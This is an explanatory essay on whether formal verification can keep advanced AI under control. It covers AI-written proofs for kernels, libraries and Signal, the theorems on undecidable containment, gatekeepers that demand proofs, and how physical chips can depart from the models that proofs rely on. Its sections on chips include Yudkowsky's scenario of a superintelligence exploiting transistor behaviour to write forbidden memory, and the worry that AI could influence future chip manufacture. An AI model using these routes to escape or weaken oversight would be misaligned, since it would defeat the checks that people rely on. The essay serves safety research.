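For a long time, the main objection to machine-checked proofs of software was the labour they required. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do) whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. At that rate of 435 lines of code per person per year, the Linux kernel, with around 40 million lines, would take about 92,000 person-years. The work on seL4 exposed 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing and other checks had caught only 16.

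In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues tested whether language models could write both a program and its proof from a specification written by a person, which Tegmark calls vericoding. The models succeeded on 82% of 3,029 specifications in Dafny, 44% of 2,334 in Rust and 27% of 7,141 in Lean (counts from the newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?, 2025). Dafny's rate was higher partly because it fills in many routine steps automatically. The problems also differed between languages, so the figures don't measure the languages alone. On the easier task of proving that existing Dafny programs met their specifications, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

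Most of those problems were short exercises. The projects of 2026 dealt with real software.

| Target | Size of target | Lines of proof | Who wrote the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | People, over 20 person-years |
| xv6 kernel (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | AI agents |
| One library test program (2026) | About 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 | Claude |
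| Signal test program (2026) | One-to-one messaging | 6.5 million | AI agents, in four weeks |

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announces the work with the widest scope, which Anthropic did with the company Theorem. That work started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding huge numbers of semi-random inputs to small test programs called harnesses. Claude produced proofs for 239 of these harnesses, covering 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

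According to *Pre-QED* (2026), the proofs establish that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation and no failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system does and however memory is laid out. The number of such inputs has over 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try a noticeable share of them. Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory-safety flaws, such as reading beyond the end of a list, made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year.

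EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of these proofs. Each proof covers one single-threaded program, compiled for RISC-V chips, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of chip. The proof does not cover any part of a library that the harness never calls.

Most importantly, a program can run without crashing and still give wrong results. Some harnesses check more, for instance by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original, but a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would pass that test. *Pre-QED* criticises the choice of harnesses as a basis for verification. This seems fair, because programmers wrote them to provoke crashes, not to define what a library should do.

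The xv6 project proved properties of a small operating system that universities use for teaching. Its proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, ten times the ratio for seL4. AI-written proofs are long-winded, but this hardly matters when nobody has to read them. At that ratio, a proof for Linux would run to nearly 10 billion lines, about fifty times what the Anthropic project produced in a few weeks. Linux code would probably be harder to verify, but the amount of work is no longer absurd.

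*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), the paper on xv6, proves that the kernel doesn't crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. It acknowledges that it doesn't prove that every program keeps making progress, or that one program can't read another's data. Someone using a kernel to confine an AI would want that last property most. The seL4 team proved a version of it in 2013.

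In November, Google DeepMind aimed at a richer specification, for the messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe proofs that reach from the app's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover setting up a conversation between two people and exchanging messages, in a small test program linked to Signal's library. They leave out how the program generates keys. They also assume that the underlying ciphers are hard to break, an unproved assumption that everyday encryption relies on too. A separate, more idealised proof addresses attacks by a future quantum computer, but it covers only the secrecy of the opening handshake.

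### Where verified software has failed

Bugs do turn up in software that people call verified. Three older and newer cases show fairly consistently where they come from.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. It comes with a proof that the translated program does what the original does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to eleven compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After the developers fixed those, Yang's team found no wrong translations in CompCert in about six years of processor time, though they found some in every other compiler they tested.

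In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which many computers have to agree on shared data, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, and came from wrong assumptions about how those two behave. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

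The same thing happened with AI-written proofs in 2026. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes tests of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct on their own. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the program itself, but the tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

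Code that people prove has held up very well, and the failures have mostly come from the assumptions around it. That is encouraging for the defender, who can concentrate on a much smaller area. But those failures were mostly accidental bugs, and an intelligent attacker would target the assumptions deliberately. In 2024, for example, somebody smuggled a backdoor into the compression library liblzma through the files used to build it, not through the decoder's source code. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, later used AI agents to prove that parts of the library's source code are memory-safe, and found a flaw in the process. A proof about the source code would not have excluded the backdoor.

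Proving properties of the finished machine code, as the Anthropic and DeepMind projects did, closes that gap. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this because it also removes the need to trust the compiler, but says the part that must still be trusted is huge. A backdoor that never crashes would satisfy a specification that only forbids crashing. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which program were proved.

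A valid proof can also be of the wrong statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two arguments don't match. Such a mismatch is harmless to a defender as long as the final statement is right. A mistranslated final statement would be far more serious, because the checker would accept a proof that guaranteed something other than what the defender intended.

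Testing the specification as well as the program can catch this. The DeepMind team put two of Signal's old bugs back into test versions and obtained machine-checked proofs that each one violated a security theorem. If the specification had still held with the bugs in place, it would have been too weak. The method only tests for kinds of bug that somebody already knows about.

A computer can check a proof far more easily than anyone can find one, but people still have to check what the proof means. The Signal proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, consisting of the security specifications and a description of how the chip's instructions behave. If a careful reviewer gets through 100 lines an hour, reading them would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the four weeks the agents took to write the whole 6.5-million-line proof.

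Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their company sells help with this. People will be tempted to let AI write the specifications too. That may be fine for finding ordinary bugs, but with a hostile AI it would remove most of the protection the checker provides, since no program can check a specification against what people wanted but never wrote down.

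## Theorems on what no checker can decide

Machine-checked proof works best on software that people designed with a proof in mind. A defender may also have to judge other software, perhaps written by a hostile AI, and several theorems limit how well any checker can judge it. These limits apply however fast the checker is or however clever its designers were, so critics of Tegmark and Omohundro cite them as mathematics that puts the defender at a disadvantage.

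### A program that contradicts its judge

In 1936 Alan Turing studied what people now call the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program can show that it stops, but can't show that it runs forever, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

A perfect halting checker would be remarkably powerful. A dozen lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop at the first one. The checker would have settled in one run whether that program ever stops, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Turing's argument that there is no such checker takes four steps:

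1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and always answers correctly with "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use it to write a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary runs the checker to find out what that program does when given its own text. If the answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
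3. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Either way the checker is wrong about Contrary, but it was supposed to be right about every program. So there can be no such checker.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which a checker can easily determine.

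No checker can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever print the letter X. Given any program and input, one can write a second program that runs the first on that input with its printing switched off and then prints X. The second program prints X exactly when the first one stops. A perfect checker for printing X could therefore also be used to decide whether any given program stops on a given input, which is impossible.

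These theorems limit attackers too, since an AI looking for a way out can't have a perfect detector of holes in arbitrary software. But they limit defenders more. If a program has a hole, an attacker who keeps trying more inputs, and running each for longer, will eventually find it and can see that the attack worked. A defender wants to confirm that a program has no holes, and no mechanical method can do this for every program that has none.

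### From printing an X to harming people

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same argument to AI. It describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly determines whether running R on D will harm anyone.

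The proof then defines a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and then runs a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts, so a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem.

This proves that no checker can correctly judge every program for harm, but a defender wants to judge one particular AI. To extend the result to a single AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that its instructions include at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

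*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects to the first assumption because engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It compares the theorem to a limit in mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. CSER accepts, however, that complex programs may remain hard to predict in practice.

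The second assumption probably matters more. HaltHarm is dangerous only on a machine where the harmful routine works. A web browser, for example, runs programs from strangers, and nobody can predict in general what they will do. But if the browser never passes on a request to read the user's files, nobody needs to know whether a program would have made one. Engineers can try to prove once that the browser never passes on such requests, and the proof would then cover every program it runs.

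Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose a similar arrangement for AI models that always finish their calculations. A judge function inspects each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. This avoids Rice's theorem because the function judges one finished output instead of everything a program might ever do. Melo and colleagues accept that the judge function is hard to define, takes extra computing time and may make the model less accurate.

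Alfonseca and colleagues also hold that the checker would have to simulate the AI. In online comments on Dickson's critique of formal verification, Omohundro pointed out that there are other ways to establish what a system will do. His example is a weight on an ideal spring. Because its total energy stays constant, we know without simulating its motion that if somebody pulls it 5 centimetres from its resting position and lets go, it will never swing further than 5 centimetres from that position.

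Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people can predict what many programs will do, and that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. But they doubt that formal verification can help, because it covers only restricted kinds of program and input, while a superintelligence would take in the state of the world and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty.

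They illustrate the difficulty with Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. One with only five states runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. When they published, nobody knew whether another five-state machine ran longer before stopping. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that none does. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops. Since even tiny programs can be extremely hard to predict, a defender has good reason not to accept arbitrary ones.

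### An order that no machine can obey

Yampolskiy defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He considers the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop, because the passenger probably wants a toilet. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order.

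He argues that none of these gives both safety and complete control. His proof for explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which an AI violates whether it obeys or not. But no person could carry out that order either, and a passenger has all the control they need if the car ignores it and still brakes on command. The paradox shows that no system can obey every possible order, which is a much weaker result than showing that people can't keep a system safe.

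Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem. He concedes the main reply to it, which is that designers choose which AI to build, so they needn't judge one "as if gifted to us by aliens". But he thinks they will end up having to, because safety-minded researchers are unlikely to build the first AGI. He estimates that about 1% of AI researchers are safety-minded, since a leading AI conference drew over 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if they were ten times as productive as their colleagues, he gives them at most a 9% chance of building AGI first.

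Attendance at a workshop is a poor measure of how much care companies take, and the estimate is about what people will do, which no theorem can prove. Yampolskiy himself accepts that partial control may be possible, and that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, though never completely safe.

### A checker that may answer "don't know"

The simplest reply to the halting problem is that a defender doesn't have to judge every program. A gatekeeper, like the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, can refuse any program that comes without a proof. Omohundro made this reply in the same comments, writing that the halting problem concerns software in general, but "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". He thinks an AI that can't supply a proof shouldn't act in a dangerous setting.

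Turing's contradiction does not arise if the checker may answer "don't know". Suppose the program Contrary loops forever if the checker answers "stops", and stops on any other answer. If the checker answers "don't know", Contrary stops, and the checker has said nothing false.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, show that this solution has a drawback. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be all three.

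Their proof uses a program much like the new version of Contrary. If the checker is safe and always finishes, it can't answer "stops", because Contrary would then run forever and make the answer false. Contrary therefore gets some other answer and stops. Anyone who trusts the checker can use this argument to prove that Contrary stops, but the checker can never give that answer. Upgrading the checker doesn't help for long, because somebody can write a new Contrary around the upgraded version.

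Allowing some error doesn't remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that always finish and give probabilities accurate to within 0.25. Any such system must abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their definitions are strict, that looser ones may be good enough in practice, and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that call the AI judging them may become less unusual as AI systems become more general.

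The gatekeeper in this example has to turn away a harmless program, but few people will want that program because its only job is to contradict the gatekeeper. People have the same weakness. If a program runs forever when a certain mathematician announces that it stops, and stops otherwise, that mathematician can never correctly announce that it stops, even though it does stop if the mathematician says nothing.

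### An AI that rewrites itself

A proof about today's version of an AI may not apply to tomorrow's. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version, and a safety property as a set of acceptable behaviours. Its main theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, if a rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule will leave that program's safety status unchanged. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of keeping the same safety status after the next change.

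Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent safety certificate. (In a similar spirit, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour.)

This conclusion seems too strong. Suppose an AI may propose any new version of itself, but a gatekeeper installs it only if it comes with a valid proof of safety, and otherwise keeps the old one. This never turns a safe version into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the first version is safe, then by induction all later ones are too, just as the rule for the electronic door held through any number of codes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though the AI then has less room to improve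 itself, but doubts that attaching a proof to each version solves more than a problem of timing.

The gatekeeper does have to stay out of the AI's reach. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a gatekeeper that requires proof could approve a weaker replacement for itself but not an equally strong one. People can avoid this problem by leaving the old gatekeeper in place.

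Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AI to supervise another only moves the problem to the supervisor. A supervisor able to assess everything a general AI does must be just as general, and a weaker one can assess only part of its behaviour. This objection is fair against testing but much weaker against a proof, which covers every input and needs only a simple checker. Gumbau Mezquita adds that the theorems don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Whether a particular one ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

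### Real machines are finite

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with *n* bits has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it gets no new input and is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. In principle, running it for that long therefore shows whether it ever stops.

This is impractical for all but the tiniest memories. A memory of 300 bits, about enough to store a seven-word sentence, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Running through them at a billion billion steps a second would take about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years.

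A checker can't always determine quickly whether a program will stop within a time limit. For any limit of *T* steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that won't stop within it. A person who trusts the checker can prove that in a few lines, but the checker has to output "don't know" unless it runs for almost *T* steps itself.

Neural networks present much the same difficulty. Melo and colleagues note that a network always finishes if it passes each input through a fixed number of layers, so the halting problem does not arise. But checking its output for every possible input of *L* bits takes 2ᴸ runs, which is about 10²³⁶ for black-and-white images of only 28 by 28 pixels.

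However, a short proof can cover a huge number of states. Suppose a 300-bit counter starts at 0 and keeps adding 2. It passes through about 10⁹⁰ numbers before it returns to 0, but none of them is odd, because adding 2 never changes the last bit. By 1990 engineers could verify some circuits with more than 10²⁰ states, using methods that treat many states together. These methods rely on the circuits' regular structure, and without such structure, knowing that a machine is finite doesn't help much.

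Gumbau Mezquita points out that certifying a property for all finite machines at once is again undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A defender rarely needs such a certificate, because an AI runs on particular machines.

### What a gatekeeper turns away

The theorems show that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. They still allow a checker that never accepts an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones.

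Requiring a proof of safety would unavoidably make the AI forgo some legitimate actions. Suppose every safe program had such a proof. One could then decide whether any program is safe by searching for a proof while also running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer. Eventually either a proof or a violation would turn up. Since no procedure can decide this for every program, some safe programs must have no proof. Others have proofs that are too long to find or check in time.

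Linux already uses a checker of this kind for eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into its kernel. A verifier examines each program and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and use only permitted memory. Until 2019 it rejected every program with a loop, including harmless ones. Programmers rewrote their code to suit it, and eBPF still became widely used. Bugs in the verifier have also let unsafe programs through, and theorems about ideal checkers don't rule out such bugs.

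A gatekeeper for powerful AI would reject much more, including today's language models, but it could still accept programs that those models had written and proved safe. That would preserve much of the models' usefulness for tasks with exact rules. The gatekeeper would probably reject few programs that anyone wants if the rule were "never write outside this block of memory", but it would have to reject everything under the rule "never harm humans", because nobody has written an exact version of that rule.

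## Computer chips that depart from the proved design

A gatekeeper that accepts only programs with a proof still has to run them on a computer. The proof is about a mathematical description of that computer, but the physical chip may behave differently. A valid proof therefore guarantees what the program will do only as far as the chip matches the description.

### From program to silicon

A computer might have to follow the rule "never write outside this block of memory". Engineers can describe that computer at several levels of detail, and each description leaves out most of what the next, more detailed one includes.

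| Layer | What it describes | What a proof at this layer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Instructions and the data they change | The processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes |
| Digital circuit | Gates that turn 0s and 1s into other 0s and 1s | Every voltage is a clear 0 or 1, and every gate follows its rule |
| Electrical behaviour | Voltages and currents in transistors and wires | Each part stays within its stated limits, including when its neighbours are busy |
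| Underlying physics | Electrons, atoms and fields | The known laws of physics hold |

The digital description works because each gate corrects small errors in the voltages it receives. Suppose a chip runs at 1 volt, and its designers count anything under 0.3 volts as a 0 and anything over 0.7 volts as a 1. If interference raises a 0 to 0.2 volts, the next gate still treats it as a 0 and puts out very nearly the right voltage, so a chip can go through billions of steps without such errors building up. But 0.5 volts counts as neither a 0 nor a 1, so the digital description doesn't predict what the next gate will put out.

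Proofs about neighbouring layers can be combined. One theorem might state that the program keeps the rule if the processor follows its manual, and another that the processor follows its manual if every gate works. Together they prove that the program keeps the rule if every gate works. Engineers can keep replacing the bottom assumption with one about a deeper layer, but some assumption always remains, and only measurements can support it.

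Proofs cover the upper layers fairly well. The 2026 proofs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind reach down to individual machine instructions, and chip companies have been proving parts of their circuits correct for decades. They had a strong incentive after 1994, when missing entries in a table made Intel's Pentium processor get some divisions wrong, which cost the company 475 million dollars. In 2023 engineers reported a proof for a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of such numbers, as many as there are 128-bit keys, so nobody could test them all, but the proof took seven and a half hours of computing. For whole chips, engineers still rely heavily on simulation and testing.

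### Yudkowsky's chip

In 2024, while drafting a book, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue about what a superintelligence could do. He accepts that physics sets limits, and concludes that no superintelligence could travel between galaxies much faster than light, partly because standard physics forbids it and partly because the sky shows no sign of civilisations that have already spread everywhere. (Several readers found the second reason weak, since life may be very rare.) He also accepts that nothing can violate a valid proof.

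Yudkowsky then imagines an extremely thorough proof that a program containing a superintelligence never writes to a certain section of memory. The proof covers all the other software, the processor and the memory, down to the factory layout of the transistors. The layout is accurate, the axioms are those of ordinary arithmetic, and the superintelligence can't get help from anyone outside. He argues that the superintelligence could still change the forbidden memory, because real transistors can behave in ways that the proof's simple description of them leaves out. Researchers have shown that software can make some real hardware violate the assumptions of its digital model.

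Yudkowsky is right that the proof alone can't guarantee that a real chip's memory stays unchanged. The theorem has the form "if the transistors behave like this, the memory stays unchanged", and it remains true even if the real transistors behave differently. But his confident answer goes further than his argument. That some chips have had such a weakness doesn't show that every chip does, and the superintelligence might find nothing to use on a better chip.

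An attacker inside a computer also has limited means of disturbing it, since it can choose only which instructions run and when. A particle from space can flip a bit in memory, which makes the digital model wrong at that moment, but no AI can aim the particle. The dangerous differences between a chip and its model are those that some sequence of permitted instructions can cause. There are far fewer of these than ways for a chip to go wrong, though nobody has a complete list.

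### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson's objection that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world applies to much more than chips. He gave the example of a Mars lander. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming faults account for 20% of that risk, so eliminating them would still leave a failure rate of 40%.

Dickson also argues that even with a perfect proof about a machine, someone has to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring, no manufacturing defects and nothing hidden inside. A full check could mean taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access creates security risks. An inspector who could examine a thousand transistors a second would need more than three years for a chip with 100 billion. Customers who use an AI over the internet can't see the machine at all. He concludes that any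 guarantee about a physical system would need intensive and continuous inspection.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, take a similar view in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works. They quote Einstein's remark about the laws of mathematics that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". But they aren't asking for such a proof. They approve of society taking justified risks, and object to current AI development because they expect it to end in disaster, not because a small risk remains.

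Einstein's remark seems true, but it applies equally to bridges, and people sensibly trust some bridges more than others. Omohundro made much the same comparison in reply to Dickson. The world has about five million bridges, some of them centuries old, and the models engineers use to design new ones are much better than rough approximations that hold for a short time. Another reader objected that bridge design rules work for people who want the bridge to stay up. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still bring it down. The objection is strong because a hostile AI would be that kind of designer. Omohundro accepts that ordinary engineering standards aren't enough against powerful adversaries, so he wants proofs that cover everything a specified class of adversary could do.

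### The laws underneath

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson is that physicists already have a complete theory of the bottom layer, the physics of everyday conditions, so engineers can build precise models of the higher layers on it and work out how far a device could stray from its intended behaviour. He relies here on the physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021).

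Carroll's theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity, restricted to fairly weak gravity. He argues that it holds for energies up to at least 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, because physicists have thoroughly studied collisions up to that energy. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by moving through 1 volt, so an electron in a 1-volt chip gains about one. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electronvolts. Carroll puts everyday life below 10⁹ electronvolts, a generous limit that includes nuclear reactions.

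Nobody has tested the theory in every everyday situation, so Carroll needs a reason to trust it in the untested ones. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail, and astronomers had to find out from the orbit of Mercury. The kind of theory Carroll uses comes with a cutoff energy, and unknown physics above that energy should have only tiny effects far below it. An undiscovered particle could still make a difference if it interacted noticeably with ordinary matter, but then colliders should be able to produce it. One measurement at the CERN laboratory effectively counted the kinds of light particle that interact as strongly as neutrinos. The result was 2.98 ± 0.01, which fits the three known neutrinos and rules out a fourth such particle. Any unknown force at the scale of atoms must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

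An AI seems unlikely to be able to use unknown physics from inside a chip. It would have to raise the energy of particles about a hundred-billion-fold, and physicists need a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets to reach such energies. Omohundro points out that nature occasionally produces much higher ones. In 1991 a detector recorded a cosmic ray of 3.2 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, but he thinks an adversary would find such particles extremely difficult to generate. He wants defenders to calculate the minimum time and energy needed to reach conditions that known physics doesn't cover, and ideally to have infrastructure that detects anyone trying.

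He also has a plan for the layers in between. He says today's chips keep the layers apart fairly well, and he considers the known hardware failures a reason for more proof. New chips should, in his view, come with a proof that their electrical behaviour implements the digital design. For flawed chips already in use, he proposes that people model which patterns of use cause trouble and that AI then rewrite programs to provably avoid those patterns. A gatekeeper could enforce this by adding a ban on those patterns to the rule that every program has to obey. This would protect only against patterns that somebody had modelled, and Yudkowsky is mostly worried about the others.

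### A chip with billions of parts

The effects that make real chips depart from their digital models are mostly ordinary electrical ones, at energies around one electronvolt. Physicists had understood the relevant laws for decades, but engineers had left the effects out of the digital model or thought them too small to matter. Carroll's argument against new physics therefore doesn't address the most likely problem. He gives good reasons, though not a proof, for his conclusion about the lower level of physics, and he says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that anyone has the correct theory of the higher levels.

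Calculating a chip's behaviour exactly from the basic laws of physics is infeasible. Describing just the spins of 300 electrons can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Approximations need much less computation but can be badly wrong. For decades, the standard one put silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, at roughly half the measured 1.1 electronvolts. Slower methods come closer, but chip engineers use the measured value.

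Readers of the exchange between Dickson and Omohundro argued about how much this matters. One thought that the links between levels of physics depend too much on measurements at the higher level to allow anything like formal verification. Another replied that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out, and can do a finer calculation to check whether it matters. The second reader's view seems closer to what a defender needs, because it's enough to know that a voltage stays below 0.3 without calculating whether it is 0.11 or 0.12.

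Omohundro therefore wants to bound behaviour instead of simulating it, as with the weight on a spring. One way is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. These ranges can become too wide to be useful. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but the simplest interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two *x*s as if they could differ. Splitting the original range into ten parts narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1, but splitting each of a hundred quantities into ten gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Omohundro expects advanced AI provers to find tighter bounds with cleverer methods, which is quite plausible given their progress in 2026.

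The regular structure of chips should help defenders. Electrical disturbances mostly weaken with distance, so engineers could try to prove that one memory cell keeps its value whatever the cells around it do. A single proof would cover billions of identical cells. It would need a safety margin, because distant parts of the chip still share a power supply and heat each other.

But the cells aren't quite identical. Suppose each transistor is meant to contain 100 atoms of an added element, and the atoms land at random during manufacture. A typical transistor will be off by about 10. On a chip with 10 billion transistors, about 200 will have 160 atoms or more. If the designers make the chip tolerate anything below 200 atoms, only about one chip in 100 million will have a transistor outside the limit. Raising the limit by a quarter, from 160 to 200, therefore makes bad transistors about 20 billion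 times rarer. This asymmetry favours the defender, much as adding bits to a key does, although wider tolerances usually make a chip slower or bigger.

The calculation relies on the average being right. If the factory's average drifted from 100 to 130 atoms, every chip would have about 75 transistors outside the limit. Omohundro distinguishes randomness that an adversary can't affect, for which ordinary statistics are good enough, from apparent randomness that an adversary can influence. In his example, a mechanical engineer's model of a steel beam may be excellent, but it no longer applies if somebody has tampered with the beam's manufacture. An AI can't change where the atoms landed in an existing chip, but it might influence where they land in future chips if AI systems help to design chips and run the factories.

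Defenders can also write proofs that assume less about the hardware. Many servers store 8 extra bits with every 64 bits of memory, which lets them correct any single wrong bit in the group and detect any two. A proof for such a machine can assume that at most one bit per group goes wrong between checks, rather than none. Operators can also tell from the corrections that something is disturbing the memory. This works very well against accidents, because three random errors rarely fall in the same group, but an attacker may be able to cause three errors in one group deliberately.

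The chip that checks the proofs may be easier to protect than the chip that runs the AI. A proof checker runs its own short program and treats the AI's proof purely as data, so the AI has much less influence over what the hardware does. The chip can also be simple. Intel's 386 processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors, while Nvidia's B200 AI chip has 208 billion. Its transistors can also be larger, which makes them vary less. One meant to contain 10,000 added atoms would typically be off by 1% rather than 10%. But such a chip would be slow, and a proof that a modern processor checks in an hour might take a chip like the 386 a few months. The approved program would also still have to run on some chip, most likely a modern one whose electrical behaviour nobody has proved anything about.

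## A mechanical lock and a DNA synthesiser

Chip engineers specify exactly what a chip should do in its manual, but most physical devices have no such description. To prove one of these devices safe, someone must first write down what must never happen and what an attacker could try. Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that this is possible, because a defence has to cover every possible action and nobody can think of them all.

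This objection combines two problems, and a mechanical lock mainly illustrates one while a DNA synthesiser mainly illustrates the other. The bad outcome for a lock is easy to state, because it is the bolt drawing back for someone without the key. It is much harder to describe everything a burglar might do to the lock. A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules to order, and every possible order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so the possible actions are easy to describe. It is hard to define which of them are harmful.

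### A bet on an unpickable lock

In 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro published a list of 14 projects that could advance provable safety. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Engineers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, verify human designs and have AI generate new ones. Such a lock would be useful in itself, because many front doors today can be opened with a technique that takes no skill.

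Hatfield-Dodds, who thinks people claim too much for formal verification, called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" for the approach. He offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

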